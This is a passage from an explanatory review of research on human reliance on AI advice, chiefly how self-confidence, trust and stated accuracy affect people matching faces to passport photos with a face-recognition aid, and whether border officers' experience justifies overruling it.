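Actual skill had almost no relation to reliance in either group (correlations of −0.03 and −0.04). With the poor AI, reliance depended more on how good students thought they were than on how good they actually were. The ratings they gave before the first problem already showed this pattern, so losing confidence after following bad advice cannot fully explain it.

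The researchers also concluded that the students were overconfident. The students' average self-ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared them with skill scores of 0.18 and 0.17. Those skill scores appear to be a mistake, because −36 on a scale from −100 to 100 corresponds to 0.32. The true gap is therefore much smaller. It is also hard to interpret, because the students rated how good they were at designing trusses and did not estimate how many problems they would get right.

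Confidence and accuracy tend to go together, as PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* points out, so their effects on accepting advice are hard to separate. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner’s identity can tell* (2024), participants judged which display of moving dots had a direction closer to vertical, rated their confidence, and then saw the answer of a human or machine partner. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they would change their minds than the accuracy of their first answer or the difficulty of the task. This suggests that feeling confident has an effect of its own. A stronger test would randomly raise or lower people's confidence, without changing their skill, and see whether they then accepted less or more advice.

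### Self-confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Li and colleagues tested whether people's self-confidence changes when an AI displays its own confidence. They gave 270 American adults eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone. For each question they gave an answer and a confidence level from 51% to 100%.

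The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions, or 80%, and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall. Participants without its help were right 64% of the time.

The researchers measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's. The gap narrowed by 0.42 standard deviations when participants started working with the AI, and after the AI was removed it was still 0.30 standard deviations narrower than at the start. Some people became more confident and others less. The AI's role made no detectable difference, whether it advised the participant, shared the decision as an equal or made the decision while the participant watched.

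Immediate feedback weakened the drift. With feedback, the gap did not differ significantly between the first and last stages. Most of the drift remained in the group without feedback. Border officers seldom learn whether they were right, so their situation is closer to that group's.

Every participant saw the AI's confidence, so no comparison group answered all 120 questions without it. Practice might have led people to give less extreme ratings, which would also have brought many of them closer to 80%. But the gap widened slightly again after the AI was removed, which practice does not easily explain.

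Moving toward the AI's confidence can improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on their initial confidence. If someone who is right 64% of the time goes from 72% confident to the AI's 80%, their overconfidence doubles from 8 to 16 percentage points. If they start at 95%, moving to 80% reduces their overconfidence from 31 points to 16. When working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence worsened their calibration. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and the remaining 44 were underconfident.

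Before working with the AI, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The researchers found no significant relation between accuracy and confidence while participants worked with the AI or afterwards.

Li and colleagues measured each person's calibration by sorting that person's answers into four bands of confidence. They took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, then averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. Among the 90 participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with larger calibration errors more often kept a wrong answer when the AI's advice was right (a correlation of 0.34). They were less likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice (−0.23), but their final accuracy was somewhat lower (−0.22).

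According to the researchers, inflated self-confidence made people keep their own answers. If so, displaying an AI's high confidence could be partly self-defeating, since it might make people surer of answers they should give up. The correlations do not prove this explanation, because people who misjudge their own accuracy may also differ from others in other ways.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) calls this transfer of confidence a robust mechanism, citing Li and colleagues' experiment and another on over-reliance on AI advice in risky decisions. Two experiments are weak support for the word "robust", especially as predicting a stranger's income involved little risk and no expertise.

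The drift was stronger for confidence in final answers, which people gave after seeing the advice. Average confidence in these answers was 3.0 percentage points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 for first answers. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) reports that students who could use ChatGPT freely were 7.7 points more confident in their final decisions than students who worked alone. Among students with AI help, those who relied on it more were more confident, and so were those who accepted more wrong advice. The timing of the question therefore matters, because people who are confident before seeing advice tend to reject it, but accepting advice can also make people more confident afterwards.

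This later confidence is also a poor guide to performance. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which people with AI help scored higher on logical reasoning tests but significantly overestimated their results.

People's initial answers can also change as they use an AI. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* describes six studies of corporate credit rating, each with three sessions, in which the AI was better than its users. With experience, users' initial estimates moved closer to the AI's. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that their overall accuracy also improved. They may have learned from a better source, but a person who has learned to think like the AI may be less likely to notice its mistakes.

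### Attempts to adjust self-confidence

If misplaced self-confidence causes bad decisions, changing it might improve them. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this could bring gains of 47.6% from reducing under-reliance and 51.6% from reducing over-reliance. The researchers asked 121 people in Britain to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. Each person made 20 predictions, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers told participants that the AI was either 51% or 80% accurate.

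Confident people were reluctant to follow even an AI described as 80% accurate, accepting its prediction 29.8% of the time when they disagreed with it. People with low confidence accepted predictions from an AI described as 51% accurate more often, 39.8% of the time.

The estimated gains come from comparing how often people accepted right and wrong advice when they disagreed with the AI.

| Self-confidence | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
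|---|---|---|
| High | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% |

People with low confidence accepted correct advice 13.3 percentage points more often than confident people (a relative increase of 47.6%). Confident people accepted wrong advice 22.3 percentage points less often (a relative decrease of 51.6%). The paper describes these as gains in team performance, but they are differences in acceptance rates, and the final decisions did not become 50% more accurate.

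The scenario also assumes perfect control over people's confidence, which Takayanagi and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Getting both gains would require lowering a person's confidence whenever the AI was right and raising it whenever the AI was wrong, but anyone who knew which was the case could tell the person the answer instead.

Lowering everyone's confidence would be easier but much less useful. If the differences in the table are entirely due to confidence, lowering it would make people accept 13.3 percentage points more of the right advice and 22.3 points more of the wrong advice. Accuracy would improve only if the AI were right in more than 63% of disagreements (22.3 / 35.6). The differences may partly reflect knowledge, since confident people accepted right advice more often than wrong advice and people with low confidence did not.

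The researchers could predict whether a person's confidence would be high or low with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that changing the wording of information might change confidence. They randomly gave participants positive, negative or neutral versions of the same facts, and those who read the positive or negative versions were more confident than those who read the neutral ones. Confidence correlated only weakly with the strength of the wording (0.22). Nobody tested whether rewording the summaries would help people use the AI's advice better.

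Another approach is to tell people whether they or the AI is more likely to be right, without trying to change their self-confidence. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, developed a way to estimate this for each case. A person first judges some sample cases. Software infers the rules the person seems to be using, and the person corrects them. The software then applies those rules to similar cases with known answers to estimate how often the person would get such cases right.

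In another experiment with the income task, Ma and colleagues tried three ways of using the estimates and compared them with two other arrangements. Of the 293 people who completed the experiment, 289 gave valid responses. The AI was right 70% of the time.

| What participants had | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| AI advice with both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
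| Own answer first if they were more likely to be right, otherwise advice first | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden if they were more likely to be right | 75.4% |

All three methods did better than either the AI alone or people alone. The improvement over showing only the AI's confidence was statistically significant for the method that changed the order of answer and advice, and narrowly missed significance for the other two. The methods reduced the acceptance of wrong advice without significantly reducing the acceptance of correct advice overall. But when the AI was right and not very confident, people who were not shown its answer did worse than those who saw its advice and confidence.

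Of the 59 people who saw both estimates, 19 said they followed whichever was higher and 15 said they ignored them. Some doubted that software could estimate how good they were.

Li and colleagues also cite later work by Ma's group on calibrating people's self-confidence directly, using rewards, immediate feedback and thinking exercises. Feedback can fail, however, even in much better conditions than those at a passport desk. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025) reports on 3,388 tournament chess players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years' experience. Every player had a public rating based on results, yet on average they claimed to be 89 points better than their ratings. A player 89 rating points stronger than an opponent would expect to win about 63% of the game points between them.

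## Matching faces to passport photos with an AI aid

Unlike solving chess puzzles or predicting incomes, matching faces is part of a border officer's job. Psychologists have studied how people do it with advice from a face recognition system. The researchers know the right answer for every pair of photographs, so they can compare the accuracy of people alone, the system alone and people using the system. An accurate system usually makes people better at the task, but most would do better still by copying its answers.

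### How two images become "same" or "different"

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) describe how facial recognition software finds the face in each image and turns it into a vector, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers. Developers train the software so that two images of the same person produce similar lists, even when the lighting or hairstyle differs.

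The software then calculates how similar the two lists are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. To find it, the software multiplies the two numbers in each position, adds up the results and divides the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose each face had only two numbers. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is (12 − 12) / 25, or 0. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

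The system uses a threshold to turn a score into an answer. In the network that Carragher and Hancock used, a score of 0.40 or more means "same" and anything lower means "different". The score is not a probability, so 0.40 does not mean a 40% chance that the faces match. Other systems use other scales and thresholds.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, limits both errors at automatic passport gates, which compare a live photograph with the one stored in the passport. Under a 2015 standard, the gates must accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. A gate at the 5% limit would send about 500 of every 10,000 genuine travellers to an officer.

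A threshold also discards information. Scores of 0.41 and 0.90 both produce the answer "same", although the first is much more likely to be wrong. A person who sees only the answer cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Early evidence that advice shifts judgement

Carragher and Hancock put people's typical error rates in matching unfamiliar faces at 10% to 20% for good photographs, and above 30% for images more like those in real identity checks. A good AI aid can therefore help a great deal.

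In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann tested how an unreliable aid affects face matching. They labelled pairs of faces "same", "different" or "unresolved" and told participants that the labels came from a face recognition system. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Participants were more accurate when the label was right than when it was wrong or unresolved. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that these participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them.

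Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used labels that were right only half the time, no better than chance. People still shifted their similarity ratings for pairs of faces towards the label.

Neither experiment measured how well the same people did without labels, so they could not establish whether the advice helped or harmed them overall. The invented systems were also far less accurate than real ones, and they made errors on random pairs, whereas a real system is most likely to fail on pairs that score close to its threshold.

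Carragher and Hancock took their aid's answers from a real face recognition network. The network made no mistakes on their test, so they reversed some of its answers, mostly on the pairs closest to the threshold for a match. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and another 84 with the aid. The table gives the results of three of the five experiments.

| Accuracy of the aid | Participants knew the accuracy | People alone | People with the aid |
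|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Yes | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 92.9% | Yes | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | No | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Yes | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | No | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The good aids improved people's accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points, but people using them still scored 9 to 14 points below the aid. The bad aid did not significantly reduce accuracy, even for people who knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Participants may have noticed its mistakes on pairs they found easy.

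### Who gained most from the aid

In a 2024 experiment, researchers in Adelaide and Stirling examined whether trust and self-confidence explain who benefits from such an aid. They recruited 160 American adults online. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with the aid, and half the pairs in each round were mismatches. The aid was right on 38 of the 40 pairs, and the researchers told participants in the instructions that it was 95% accurate.

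Between the two rounds, participants saw three sample answers from the aid, two right and one wrong. They then rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in their own face matching, both from 0 to 10. Together, the ratings gave a measure of relative trust. Participants gave them before using the aid, which matters because people who rate an aid afterwards may just be reporting how well they did.

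Average accuracy rose from 82.2% when people worked alone to 91.3% with the aid. The researchers measured each person's improvement as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who went from 26 right answers to 33 avoided seven of a possible 14 mistakes, or 50%. Someone who went from 36 to 38 also improved by 50%, avoiding two of a possible four. Without this adjustment, skilled people would seem to use the aid badly because they had few mistakes left to avoid.

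People with higher relative trust improved more (a correlation of 0.32). The 25 people who thought they were better than the aid achieved a median of 22% of their possible improvement, compared with 60% for the others. At those rates, a person who made seven mistakes alone would avoid one or two of them in the first group and about four in the second.

Those 25 people had no good reason for their confidence, since their unaided accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the others. Across all participants, self-confidence had almost no relation to unaided accuracy, whether people rated their confidence before the first round (a correlation of 0.12) or after it (0.09). Neither correlation was statistically significant.

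On average, the participants underestimated their own accuracy. After the first round they guessed that they had got 64% right, but they had actually got 82% right. They also trusted the aid more than themselves, with average ratings of 7.5 for the aid and 5.9 for themselves. If people always followed whichever they trusted more, a person with those ratings would have accepted every answer from the aid, but only a few participants did. Relative trust seems to affect how inclined people are to accept advice, but it doesn't determine what they do in each case.

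Participants even seemed to expect to make the aid's answers worse. They knew it was right 95% of the time, but on average they predicted they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to beat it. They may not have considered copying every answer, which would have guaranteed 95%.

The experiment did not deliberately raise or lower participants' trust, so it cannot prove that trust caused the improvement. Trusting the aid could help only because it was much better than most participants. In the truss-design experiment, where the AI was poor, people did better by rejecting its advice.

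Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found no such relation. Their 56 participants answered ten questions about trust in AI, and their total scores had a correlation of −0.08 with their accuracy when using the aid. The questions, adapted from a survey on police use of AI, measured general attitudes. The Adelaide and Stirling researchers asked about a particular aid and task, which is probably a better guide to how people use that aid. Mueller and colleagues also found a modest correlation, 0.34, between people's estimates of their own accuracy and their actual accuracy, so people may have a little insight into their skill at matching faces.

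### What trust cost

People who trusted the aid were worse at catching its mistakes. Before the second round, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. The aid gave two wrong answers in that round, one on a matching pair and one on a mismatch. Those who trusted it judged an average of 1.06 of these two pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 among those who did not. Without advice, the two groups did about equally well on the same kind of difficult pair (1.55 and 1.57).

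The wrong advice therefore misled both groups, but it misled the trusting group more. The evidence for this difference is weak because it rests on two pairs per person and an analysis the researchers had not planned.

Trusting the aid still helped overall on this test. People who trusted it gave about 0.25 fewer correct answers on the pairs where it was wrong, but their median improvement was 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for those who did not trust it, a difference of one and a half pairs out of 40. The balance could be different at a border, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm.

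The averages across all 160 people imply that each person corrected 1.1 of the aid's two mistakes but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 right answers, introducing more than two errors for every one they removed.

### The fifteen people who made no mistakes

Individual scores varied a good deal around the average. With the aid, 37 participants scored exactly 95%, 22 scored 97.5% and 15 scored 100%. Together they make up 46% of the sample.

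Of the 37 people who matched the aid's score of 95%, only eight accepted all its answers. Another eight corrected both of its mistakes but also overturned two of its correct answers. The other 21 must have corrected one mistake and overturned one correct answer.

The 15 people with perfect scores accepted all 38 of the aid's right answers and rejected both wrong ones. They had averaged 86.2% alone, compared with 79.2% for the 86 people whose aided scores were lower than the aid's own. But those who made a single mistake with the aid had averaged 86.4% alone, so unaided skill does not explain why they fell short of a perfect score. People who trusted the aid more also tended to be more accurate when using it (a correlation of 0.25). The researchers concluded that the best users are probably skilled people who also trust the aid, because skill helps them spot its mistakes and trust stops them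 from overriding its right answers.

That is plausible, and it would matter for recruitment, but nobody tested whether these 15 people could get a perfect score again. A perfect score over 40 pairs can be partly luck. Three other participants had perfect scores working alone but made one, two and three mistakes with the aid. The test was also easier than the researchers had intended.

### What happens without an accuracy figure

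In the first of three experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people how good an AI aid is helps them judge it more accurately. They used FaceNet, an openly available face recognition model that was right on 92.9% of their pairs.

In that experiment, 94 participants, nearly all in Germany, judged four sets of 48 pairs. One set came with no advice. For the other three, the researchers said the AI was 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown accuracy. All the advice actually came from FaceNet, which was right about 93% of the time in every set.

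People did best when the AI's advice came without an accuracy figure. Their odds of a right answer were then 1.36 times as high as without advice, compared with 1.34 times when the advice was labelled 95% accurate and 1.19 times when it was labelled 70% accurate. In the set without a figure, 40 people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30 or 31 in each of the other three sets.

The statistical model Kokje and colleagues fitted to the results suggests a reason. It implies that a typical participant would judge a typical pair correctly with the following probabilities.

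| Stated accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

The high figure seems to have made people too ready to accept wrong advice, and the low figure seems to have made them slightly too ready to reject correct advice. People given no figure avoided both problems. Kokje and colleagues suggest that these people could approach each decision with less bias. They could also form their own impression of the AI while using it, as Carragher and Hancock's participants seem to have done with the bad aid.

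This explanation is tentative because the differences between the three sets with advice were not statistically significant. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that stating an accuracy figure brought no detectable benefit. One of the two figures was also badly wrong, so the experiment partly tested the effect of misleading people.

### Rare mismatches

In most face-matching experiments, half of the pairs are mismatches. Impostors at a border are much rarer, and people may stop noticing something they rarely see. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment without AI in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatches when a tenth of pairs were.

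In their second experiment, Kokje and colleagues repeated the comparison but gave participants advice from an AI. Each of 78 people judged three sets of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% and 5% of the pairs were mismatches. The AI was right on 37 pairs in each set. The proportion of mismatches had no significant effect on overall accuracy or on how people responded to wrong advice. But people were worse at judging mismatches than matches in all three sets, and when mismatches were rare they were biased towards answering "match".

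This is weak reassurance for border agencies because the 10% set contained only four mismatches and the 5% set only two. The results therefore depend heavily on how hard those few pairs were to judge. The sets also used different faces.

Overall accuracy is misleading here too. In the 5% set, a person who answered "match" every time would have scored 95%, beating the AI's 92.5% without detecting any impostors. The number of people who beat the AI rose from 13 in the balanced set to 26 and 29 in the other two. Some of that rise may come from people's tendency to answer "match", since that answer was nearly always right in those two sets.

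### Similarity ratings

Showing people the similarity score could help them judge each of the AI's answers, because a score near the threshold suggests that the answer may be wrong. In the third experiment, 75 people judged 160 pairs. For half of them, the AI's answer came with a rating such as "25% similar". Participants answered on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match".

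The ratings raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and all of the gain came from pairs the AI judged correctly. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse with the ratings than without them, but the difference was not significant. Most of the AI's wrong answers had scores close to the threshold, which could have warned participants, but they did not make good use of this information. The ratings also made them more certain of their decisions.

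Mueller and colleagues had more success with scores. They gave one group of Londoners only the AI's score, with an explanation of the threshold, and another group only its verdict. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but people who saw the score changed their confidence less when the score was near the threshold. People who saw the verdict changed their confidence about equally for every pair. They also became more inclined to answer "match", which caused them to miss mismatches.

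The different results may come from how the researchers presented the score. A score shown next to a verdict can look like extra support for it, while a score shown alone leaves the person to reach a conclusion. Carragher and Hancock also showed the two together and found no significant benefit. However, the AI that Mueller and colleagues used made no mistakes on their test, so the experiment could not show whether scores help people catch an AI's mistakes. Their experiment is also a clear example of under-reliance. The researchers said that the AI was more than 99.9% accurate in tests, and copying its answers would have produced a perfect result, but none of the 110 participants got every answer right.

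### Why the average person with an aid does worse than the aid alone

As the invented example in the first section showed, a person can improve on an aid only by overruling its wrong answers sufficiently more often than its right ones. Two experiments show how close people come. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants answered, saw the aid's answer and then made a final decision. In the second experiment, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people also answered first, but they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The disagreement and overruling figures for Hua and colleagues are estimates derived from their published results.

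| | Hua and colleagues | Kokje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the aid | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| First answers that were right | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| Disagreements per 1,000 decisions, aid right | about 304 | 98 |
| Disagreements per 1,000 decisions, aid wrong | about 34 | 56 |
| Right advice overruled | about 51% | 41% |
| Wrong advice overruled | about 60% | 84% |
| Final accuracy | 78.9% | 93.2% |

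In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, when people disagreed with the aid, the aid was right about nine times as often as it was wrong. To match the aid's accuracy, people had to be about nine times as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice. They were only about 1.2 times as likely, so their final accuracy was far below the aid's. In the other experiment, people were better at the task, and when they disagreed with the aid, it was right less than twice as often as it was wrong. They were twice as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice, which was just enough to beat the aid.

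The margin was only 0.7 percentage points, and people did not do significantly better than when they saw the advice from the start. Kokje and colleagues also tried letting people request advice, which they did for 27% of pairs, or similarity ratings, which they did for 13%. Neither arrangement improved overall accuracy. People who requested advice tended to be unsure and followed it more often, whether or not it was right.

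Self-confidence helps explain why people are poor at choosing which advice to overrule. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment said whether each first answer was a guess, probably right or definitely right. When the aid was right, they switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed and 7% of those where they were sure. When the aid was wrong, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 7%. Participants were using their own confidence to decide whether to switch, and this did not help them separate good advice from bad.

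Their confidence was somewhat informative, since "definite" answers were right 74% of the time and guesses 57%. But 74% is far below the aid's 92.3%. By the formula in the previous section, someone who is right 74% of the time overall has only about a 19% chance of being right when they disagree with such an aid. Most participants should therefore have accepted the aid's answer over their own, even when they felt sure.

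Time pressure made people rely on the aid more. They changed 17.7% of their answers after a two-second look and 14.8% after ten seconds. The aid also helped them more after two seconds. Hua and colleagues did not find that time pressure made people significantly more likely to accept wrong advice, but this was a weak test because the aid made only two mistakes at each viewing time.

### Errors on the same faces

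The 19% figure depends on people and software making independent errors, but their errors overlap. Carragher and Hancock compared the network's scores with the accuracy of 383 people working alone. Higher scores went with higher human accuracy on pairs showing the same person (a correlation of 0.56) and with lower accuracy on pairs showing different people (−0.27). Pairs that were hard for the network therefore tended to be hard for people too.

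In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people were right on about two-thirds of the pairs that the aid judged correctly, but on less than half of the pairs that it got wrong. The researchers had placed the aid's errors near the threshold, which accounts for some of the overlap between its errors and people's. FaceNet's errors were not set by researchers, but they also overlapped with people's. In Kokje and colleagues' follow-up, people's first answers were right 89% of the time when the AI was right and 74% when it was wrong.

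Some of this may be due to the ethnicity of the faces. Half the pairs in Kokje and colleagues' collection showed Arab men, and these pairs accounted for 11 of FaceNet's 14 errors. Nearly all the participants were white, and people generally find it harder to match faces from ethnic groups other than their own.

Asking for a second opinion only after a disagreement cannot correct an error that the person and the AI share. In the follow-up, both gave the same wrong answer in 1.9% of cases, and the person received no warning. Even someone who resolved every disagreement correctly could have scored no more than 98.1%.

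Software also makes mistakes that people should find easy to correct, such as matching a man with a woman. In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock compared an aid that failed only on pairs people find easy with one that failed only on hard pairs. They expected people to beat the first aid. According to Mueller and colleagues, people's accuracy did not differ between the two aids. People often accepted the aid's wrong answer on pairs that at least 89% of people get right alone. Overlapping errors are therefore only part of the problem, because people also miss mistakes they could correct.

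Combining a person's and an algorithm's judgements mathematically can work better than showing the person the algorithm's answer. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which researchers averaged the independent ratings of a forensic face examiner and an algorithm and achieved perfect accuracy. The examiner never saw the algorithm's answer, so it could not influence their rating. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared Carragher and Hancock's participants with several statistical models of how to combine evidence from two sources. According to Mueller and colleagues' summary, the participants performed about as well as some of the least efficient models.

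### Differences from a real border

The participants in these experiments were students and online volunteers. The results may still apply to passport officers, who in some tests have matched faces no better than the public. But none of the experiments tested people who had used such an aid at work for years. With that experience, officers might learn where the aid tends to fail, or come to trust it too much.

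Mistakes in these experiments also had no serious consequences. Kokje and colleagues offered a bonus to the best 10% of participants in their follow-up, but missing a bonus is far less serious than admitting an impostor or detaining an innocent traveller. People who face real consequences might check more carefully. They might also follow the aid more often to protect themselves from blame.

The photographs used in laboratory tests can make matching easier or harder than it is at a border. In Kokje and colleagues' study, the photographs in each matching pair were taken minutes apart, whereas a passport photograph can be ten years old. Other tests deliberately use pairs that are hard to tell apart, and most include far more mismatches than an officer would see. An accuracy of 80% or 90% in the laboratory is therefore not an estimate of accuracy at a border.

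Real systems can also be much more accurate than the aids in most of these experiments. By 2024, the best algorithms exceeded 99.9% accuracy on standard tests with good photographs, although those tests contain many easy mismatches. A better aid leaves less for a person to correct. Suppose an aid is right 99.9% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions, the aid would be right and the person wrong about 200 times, while the person would be right and the aid wrong less than once. To improve on the aid's accuracy, the person would have to be about 250 times as likely to overrule the aid in a disagreement when it was wrong as when it was right.

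These accuracy figures leave out some reasons to keep an officer at the desk. Howard and colleagues mention that people can recognise when face matching by computer is inappropriate and can deal with travellers for whom the technology fails. An officer can also ask a question or inspect the document, which participants looking at two photographs could not do.

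## Whether experience justifies the self-confidence of passport officers

Passport officers who overrule a face-matching system usually have years of practice. That is a good reason for self-confidence if practice has made them accurate and taught them when they are likely to be wrong. But in most tests, ordinary passport officers match faces about as well as students do, no matter how long they have served. Small groups of specialists do much better.

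Maryla Klajn, a doctoral researcher, spent six months with Polish guards on the border with Germany. According to Leiden University's *Paper versus practice* (2026), she concluded that guards use personal experience and judgement, together with culture and emotion, rather than rules or laws, to decide whom to wave through, question or stop. Her thesis, *Agents of change*, draws on more than 900 hours of observation and describes officials who often work under uncertainty.

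Klajn also saw racism, sexism and heavy pressure from above, so a decision that a guard attributes to experience may have other causes. Her fieldwork is good evidence of how guards decide, but unlike face-matching tests, it does not measure how often they are right.

### Passport officers tested at work

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office during normal working days. These officers assess passport applications rather than guard a border, but they routinely compare people with their photographs. They had been in the job for an average of eight years and seven months, and nearly all had taken a short course on comparing faces.

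In the main test, 34 students acted as applicants and took numbered cards to the desks of 30 officers. When an officer typed in the number, a laptop displayed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one. The officer had ten seconds to accept or reject it. The students did not know which photograph had appeared, so their behaviour could not reveal whether it matched.

The officers were wrong 10% of the time, rejecting 6% of the valid photographs and accepting 14% of the fraudulent ones. Real impostors would probably be harder to catch, because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from a small and varied group of students. In addition, half of the photographs were fraudulent, and people tend to miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare.

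Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs with no time limit. The officers took much longer but were not significantly more accurate overall. They did better only when matching a new photograph to the same person's official ID. On a standard face-matching test, the officers averaged 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, also not a significant difference.

Length of service did not correlate significantly with accuracy on any of the three tests (r = −0.24, about 0 and −0.11). Each test had about 30 officers, so these correlations are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2. Experience may therefore help a little, but it is unlikely to help much.

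Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. Some may therefore have good reason to be confident, but their years of service do not indicate which ones.

Studies of other workers mostly agree. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, tested more than 800 notaries and 70 bank tellers, who performed about as well as students. An exception is a 2017 study by Wirth and Carbon, described by Mueller and colleagues, in which German passport officers did better than novices. But the longer the officers had been in the job, the worse they did, perhaps because their initial training helped and the effect wore off.

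By the formula given earlier, an officer who is right 90% of the time has a 32% chance of being right when they disagree with an aid that is right 95% of the time. The chance falls to about 1% if the aid is right 99.9% of the time. Both figures assume independent errors. Experience could still justify overruling the aid if it helped officers recognise the cases in which they were right, but the Sydney results provide no evidence that it does.

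### Examiners and super-recognisers

Forensic face examiners compare facial images in detail, often in cases of suspected fraud, and may testify in court. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) compared seven examiners with 24 ordinary passport officers and 48 untrained people. Software had searched a database of Australian passports for the faces most similar to an applicant's. Participants had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight faces on the screen, if any, belonged to the applicant.

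The examiners were right 69.1% of the time, the ordinary officers 48.1% and the untrained people 47.6%, even though the officers did about 60 such checks a day in their normal work. The applicant was missing from half of the lists, so always answering "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, but would have caught no frauds.

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison that also included super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Participants saw 20 difficult face pairs from a 2018 proficiency test for forensic scientists and rated how strongly each pair appeared to show the same person. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair received a higher rating than a randomly chosen mismatched pair, so guessing gives 50%.

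| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices | 76.2% |
| Ten face recognition algorithms | 87.6% |
| Super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| Forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| Teams in forensic laboratories | 97.4% |

The differences between the algorithms, super-recognisers and individual examiners were not significant. The best algorithms have improved since then.

The examiners' skill would be hard to use at a passport desk. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 comparisons, or about 26 minutes each. In an earlier test, examiners did better than students when they could look at a pair for 30 seconds, but not when they had only two seconds. Super-recognisers did well even after two seconds, but they leaned towards answering "same person". Unlike the examiners, they sometimes gave that answer with great confidence when it was wrong, which at a border would mean admitting an impostor.

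Specialists have some idea of how good they are. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, analysed the answers of 57 examiners and 13 super-recognisers to another set of 20 comparisons. In both groups, the more confident people tended to be more accurate. Kendall's tau between confidence and accuracy was 0.29 for examiners and 0.54 for super-recognisers. Ignoring ties, this means that the more confident of two randomly chosen examiners is also the more accurate about 64% of the time. For super-recognisers the figure is 77%, although 13 people are too few for a precise estimate.

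To decide when to overrule an aid, officers need to know which of their own answers are likely to be right. In an experiment with 220 people, Kramer (2023, *Face matching and metacognition*) found that those who were better at matching faces were also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If that also holds for officers, the least accurate would be the worst at choosing when to overrule the aid.

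### Morphed passport photographs

A morph is a blend of two people's faces that resembles both of them. In countries where applicants supply their own photographs, one person can apply for a passport with a morph, and another can then travel on that passport. The passport is genuine, so the officer has to notice that something is wrong with the face.

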